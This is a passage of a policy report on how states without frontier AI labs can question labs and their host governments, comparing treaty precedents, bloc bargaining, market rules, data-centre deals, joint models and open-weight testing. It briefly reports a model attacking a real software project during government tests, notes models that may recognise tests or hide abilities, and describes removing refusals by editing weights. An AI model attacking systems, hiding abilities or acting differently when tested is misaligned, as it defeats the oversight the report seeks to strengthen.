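| Aviation | Any regulator asked to approve the plane | None, but the plane stays grounded | The regulator's own tests and flights | Regulators protect company data | No approval |
| Banking | Home and host supervisors | None fixed | Some inspections abroad | Strict secrecy | Restrictions or closure |
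| Securities | Members of the memorandum | None fixed | The regulator that receives the request collects the evidence | Use limited to agreed purposes | Public notice, suspension or expulsion |

A strict deadline has not guaranteed a full answer. The health regulations call for a reply within 24 hours, but China answered late and held back important facts. Aviation rules set no deadline for a manufacturer's answers, yet Boeing spent almost two years satisfying EASA because it could not sell the plane to European airlines without EASA's approval.

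### Why states accepted scrutiny

States mostly accepted these rules after disasters that other countries could see. They adopted the nuclear accident convention five months after Chernobyl, the new banking standards a year after BCCI closed, and the health regulations two years after SARS. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, probably because governments find it easier to promise a warning than to let inspectors in. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed governments, but none is known to have killed anyone. Those incidents may be enough to produce a duty to notify other countries, but inspections would be much harder to agree on.

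States also got something in return for cooperating. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance about their neighbours. A securities regulator that helps Brazil today may need Brazil's help next year. A country without a frontier AI lab can't offer access to its own lab in exchange for access to another country's. The United States and China could trade inspections, but they would have no obvious reason to share the results with Kenya.

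The greatest difference between these regimes and AI may be the balance of power. The nuclear powers wrote rules under which inspectors mainly check other countries, and they kept the right to limit inspections at home. With AI, countries that don't host the labs are asking the United States and China to accept scrutiny on behalf of far less powerful countries. Aviation is somewhat encouraging, since China and Europe each made Boeing wait for their approval. But both are among Boeing's largest markets, and a small country acting alone could not have put as much pressure on the company.

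The older regimes also had evidence that a government could not easily keep inside its borders. Radiation drifted to Sweden, patients flew to Thailand, planes crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and BCCI's depositors lost money in dozens of countries. A break-in by an AI leaves traces on the victim's server, but these may not identify the lab. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model leaves no traces abroad. An AI regime would therefore need to rely more on inspections, whistleblowers and technical proofs than the health regulations or the accident convention do.

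AI also lacks an agreed measure of danger. Nuclear inspectors can measure Iran's enriched uranium in kilograms, and health officials can count cases. AISI can report how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes, but governments have not agreed what score should trigger a warning to other countries. The computing thresholds in European and Korean law are easier to apply, but they depend on how much computing power was used to train a model rather than what it can do, so they would miss a smaller model with unusual hacking skill.

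No international body has the authority to question AI labs' claims on behalf of all governments. The AI institutes' Network has no inspectors and no right to demand an answer. The IAEA and the WHO let a small country raise a concern without confronting a powerful one alone, but both took decades to acquire their present powers, and members still refuse their requests when the stakes are high enough.

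## What states without a frontier lab could do

A state without a frontier lab has five main ways to learn more about the models that affect it. It can align with a host state, pool its requests with other states, make access to its market depend on disclosure, bargain directly with labs, or help build a model of its own. Most states could combine several of these. The times and costs below are rough estimates.

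| Strategy | Claims it helps to check | First results | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning with a host state | Capability, safeguards | Months, between close allies | Favours to the host state, less freedom to criticise it |
| Pooling requests and contacts | Incidents first, then capability | Weeks for a contact list, perhaps a year for shared tests | A few staff and some computing power |
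| Making market access depend on disclosure | All four, especially commitments | Years | A skilled regulator, delayed products, American retaliation |
| Bargaining with labs | Capability, safeguards, and incidents if the contract covers them | Months for a contract, years for a data centre | Cheap electricity and land |
| Building a model jointly | None directly | Four years or more | About $500 billion between the members |

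### Aligning with a host state

Chatham House prefers coordination among states but also sets out the case for aligning with a leading AI power. The next leap in hacking ability will probably come from the United States or China, so a state might do best to stay close to one of them. It could offer public data, energy or preferential treatment in return. A close ally can get earlier access to models. Britain's AISI, for example, tested Mythos Preview months before the EU's ENISA had a working version. The state that hosts a lab may also have information that no lab will publish, such as classified test results, and will share it only with governments it trusts.

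But an ally can still lose access when it matters most. The White House refused Britain an exemption from the June export order, and in September it asked labs to withhold new models from AISI. Someone who favors aligning with the United States could reply that AISI reportedly regained early access within weeks, and that most states have never had it.

When a government worried about risk bargains with a lab, a place in pre-release testing would be more useful to it than access to products. OpenAI offers partner countries incentives such as nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates, which gives residents a useful product but lets the government learn little about the model that an ordinary customer couldn't. Even pre-release testing would reveal little about broken promises, because a lab's home government has few reasons to expose them in its own companies.

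### Pooling requests and crisis contacts

Chatham House argues that past cyber crises showed the value of trusted information and of contacts between governments and companies. It wants the Network to share information about threats and support cross-border rapid response teams. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host informal backchannels for when official talks stall. States that negotiate as a bloc can also appeal to interests they share with labs. Labs need the trust of governments, which are their customers, and would also suffer from an attack that disrupted whole economies.

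Pooling also makes tests more informative. Ten failed attempts on a cyber range are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. If ten institutes each run ten attempts on the same model with the same set-up, and all 100 fail, that upper bound falls to about 3%. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing members, each institute would pay between $25,000 and $125,000 for its ten attempts.

Keeping the group together would be difficult. The Network was not designed for political action, and the United States belongs to it. A lab could offer one member early access in exchange for dropping an awkward question, and confidentiality terms could stop members from sharing what they learn.

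A list of crisis contacts avoids most of these problems, because states can agree on whom to call without agreeing on policy or exchanging secrets. But its benefits are modest. In the Medicare case, a call to the right official might have saved nine of the 92 days it took for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach.

### Making market access depend on disclosure

The best argument for this strategy is that a law like the EU's AI Act can make a lab hand over internal records, which are usually the only way to check whether it kept its word.

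Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks foreign regulation of American labs mostly fails and often backfires. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he expects a lab that finds a rule too burdensome to enlist the US administration against it. He argues that such rules worked best when mid-level officials could negotiate them quietly, but AI is now too prominent for that. Opponents in the United States can also discredit safety proposals there by calling them "European-style", and the regulating state uses up influence it may need for its own security. Leicht is unsure how much transparency the EU has gained beyond what California's SB 53 would have provided anyway.

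The last point is weaker for foreign governments because SB 53 gives them no access to California's confidential reports, whereas the European Commission can demand similar documents itself. Leicht's prediction about American pressure is harder to dismiss. The Commission has not yet used its strongest powers against OpenAI or Anthropic, so nobody knows how the US government would respond if it did.

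A state that accounts for 0.5% of a lab's turnover has little leverage, but twenty such states with the same rule would account for 10%, or €4 billion a year for a lab with €40 billion in turnover. Getting twenty parliaments to pass the same law could take years, though. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from the Commission's first proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models. Governments could move faster by writing common disclosure terms into their own contracts for AI services, which usually requires no new law.

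### Bargaining over data centres and contracts

Leicht would rather have states offer labs something they need. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that ordinary customers have less leverage than they think, because labs are short of computing power and serving a new country leaves less for everyone else. A state could offer cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the newest models. A lab that broke the contract could be left with an expensive data centre and no power to run it. If the US government tried to block access, American companies with money at stake would lobby against it.

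The subsidy could be fairly small. If a data centre draws 100 megawatts all year, a discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour costs the state

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.02 ≈ $17.5 million a year.

A data centre ten times larger would cost ten times as much.

But a contract cannot override an export order. Anthropic would have had to cut off a contractual partner on 12 June along with everyone else. A state that switched off the power in response would itself lose jobs and tax revenue. Leicht's deals would make a cutoff more damaging for Washington but not impossible, and he accepts that states need a fallback.

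These deals also guarantee use of a model rather than information about it. While a lab still wants its electricity, a state could also ask to test each new model, to hear within 72 hours about any incident affecting its systems, and to have an auditor check the lab's release decisions. A data centre on the state's territory would put some of the lab's hardware within reach of its courts and inspectors, although most of the logs and staff would remain abroad.

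### Building a model jointly

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, argues that even reliable access would not remove some of the danger. Europe wanted Mythos 5 for its own defence, but in July the model attacked a real software project during AISI's tests. A government that can use a model still has no say in how the lab trains it, how well the lab contains it or how quickly the lab builds the next one.

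One proposal is for mid-sized economies to pool their chips, energy, data and researchers to build frontier models together. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent. Members would have assured access to their own models and could decide what behaviour to reward in training. Distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries train the same model, makes this more practical than it used to be.

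Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newest distributed methods at the scale of the largest models, and that Europe has about a tenth of the United States' AI computing power. They also accept that a joint project would not automatically put safety first.

Leicht told Reed (2026) in an interview that a competitive AI project by Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea would need about $500 billion over four years and some three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips. They could afford the $125 billion a year, which is roughly 0.4% of their combined economic output. But he doubts that any finance ministry would pay for a speculative project with no clear customers. The United States could also withhold the chips or AI coding tools the project would need, or retaliate on tariffs or intelligence. He estimates that every six months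 of delay adds about $100 billion to the price.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest starting with a few countries and expanding later. That makes the politics easier, but a small group could afford fewer chips and would probably begin well behind the frontier.

If several states built a model together, they would gain engineers who know what to ask an American lab and can recognise an evasive answer, but they still could not see Anthropic's logs or check OpenAI's promises. They would also become host states themselves, and countries outside the project would have to put their questions about the model to those states.

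### Whether wider access endangers security

Leicht wants more countries to have frontier models but takes the arguments for restriction seriously. Criminals could misuse a model, competitors could use its answers to train cheaper models (distillation), and spies could steal the weights from a badly guarded data centre abroad. He also suggests that American intelligence agencies might want to learn which secret flaws Mythos can find before other countries fix them. An ally might accept the first three reasons, but the last would benefit the United States at the ally's expense.

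*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published by the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, argues that restrictions gain only a little time. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier. It concludes that a freely available model will match Mythos within a year, and that governments should concentrate on patching software and strengthening defences. A few months can still be valuable if people use them to repair the worst flaws, and the article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

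This dispute matters less for a government that only wants information. A list of the tests a lab ran, or a notice that its agent broke into a server, is of little use to a criminal. Running the model is riskier, so a state that wants to do so should secure its test site before it asks. Otherwise, the lab and the host state have a good reason to refuse.

### What the diplomatic proposals would make anyone disclose

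By early December 2026, governments were discussing four broad proposals. None yet created a legal duty to disclose anything.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | To whom | Deadline for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and non-sensitive evaluation results | The public, for evaluation results; otherwise unspecified | None |
| Manchester Compact | Risks and incidents | Governments and the public | "Quick", but no number of days |
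| UN framework | Serious incidents and near misses | Other countries | None proposed |
| US–China channel | Serious AI incidents | The other government | None published |

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that a French safety group complained the declaration was too weak.

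The Paris Call's wording supports that complaint. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but the text sets no date and names no recipient. They promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a lab could comply without giving any new evaluator access. On incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. If the Call had existed in August, OpenAI could have honoured it and still waited until September to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

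Two other promises could help smaller states more. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees. An engineer in San Francisco might use such a channel to warn Canada about a concealed danger, though Canada could do little to protect the engineer's job.

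Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact for the country's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would be open about what they know, and independent experts could check how they manage risks. AISI was to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 includes both main host states, as well as India and Brazil, which are outside the Network. But it works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken or block the compact.

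Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help them long before any compact exists. But Britain will seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until that law passes, labs can legally refuse British requests for early access.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he also called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Reports of near misses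 would be especially useful to foreign governments, because they could learn about a weakness before it harmed anybody.

Guterres was to leave office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor would have to complete the framework. Leicht doubts that the UN can achieve much on any issue where a major power objects. The UN's advantage is that every country has a seat, so Kenya could help write the rules without first persuading a smaller group to admit it.

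The United States and China, which have the labs, have offered other states the least. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical promises from both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). As of 17 November, the next talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

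If a Chinese AI agent broke into a hospital in Nairobi, the channel as announced would not require China to tell Kenya. It could still help indirectly, because each government will need its labs to report incidents quickly if it wants to warn the other, and could then choose to warn a third country too.

### How to question a Chinese lab

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It covers incidents in more detail than any of the four diplomatic proposals. It recommends common fields for incident reports, covering what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm. It also suggests specialist contacts in each country, criteria for escalating a case and deadlines for responding.

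One proposal for verification has three levels. Reviewers would examine records of a lab's safety commitments, which could help them check claims about those commitments. They would also test how the lab's models behave, which suits claims about capabilities and safeguards, and explore technical methods such as hardware attestation.

Contributors to the recommendations include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the Chinese AI lab MiniMax. A foreign ministry could send those companies the proposed fields and ask them to answer using those fields, though the recommendations do not represent any government's position and no lab has to follow them. Sri Lanka's CERT also contributed, so at least one team from a state without a frontier lab already has contacts in the group.

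Many governments would first have to improve their own systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had relatively stable ones.

Two cases from 2025 suggest how a Chinese lab might respond to a direct question, although both concerned personal data. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it collected about users. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's regulator got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which appointed a local representative, admitted that it had neglected Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app while it made changes. The regulator also found that the app had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company.

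A lab that wants foreign customers may therefore cooperate, whatever its home country. Questions about a model's hacking ability or escape would be more sensitive, and China's Data Security Law could require a Chinese lab to get official approval before answering. A foreign government would probably do best to write to the lab's local representative, if it has one, and to the Chinese authorities at the same time. China's internet regulator already requires security assessments of many public AI services, so it may hold relevant records, but it has no general duty to share them.

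A state could also ask a Chinese research body, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, to run a test jointly. The state would not have to ask a lab for its secrets, and each side could check the other's results.

### Testing open-weight models without permission

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so a government can often study them without asking the lab for anything. Once an institute has downloaded the weights, neither the lab nor its host state can take them back. The institute can repeat a surprising result, look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Other institutes can download the same weights, which makes pooling results much easier.

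A small state can afford to test AI models. If a server with eight AI chips rents for $3 per chip-hour, a thousand hours of testing costs $24,000, though the largest models need more than one server. At the November summit in Barbados where Guterres spoke, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries without enough computing power. Kenya could use such a pool to test how an open model answers medical questions in Kiswahili, and publish the result without anyone's approval.

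Testing safeguards on an open-weight model is less useful because users can remove many of them, for example by editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests (abliteration). An institute worried about misuse should therefore test what the model can do after its refusals are removed. The official app may also have filters that the downloaded model lacks, so the two need separate tests.

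Tests of open models also give a rough idea of what closed ones can do. If open models trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured, and hacking ability still doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed models are ahead by a factor of between

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8.

With Lambert's lag of six to nine months, the factor would be about 2.4 to 3.8. Mythos Preview far exceeded AISI's trend in the spring, so even 3.8 could be too low just after a new model appears.
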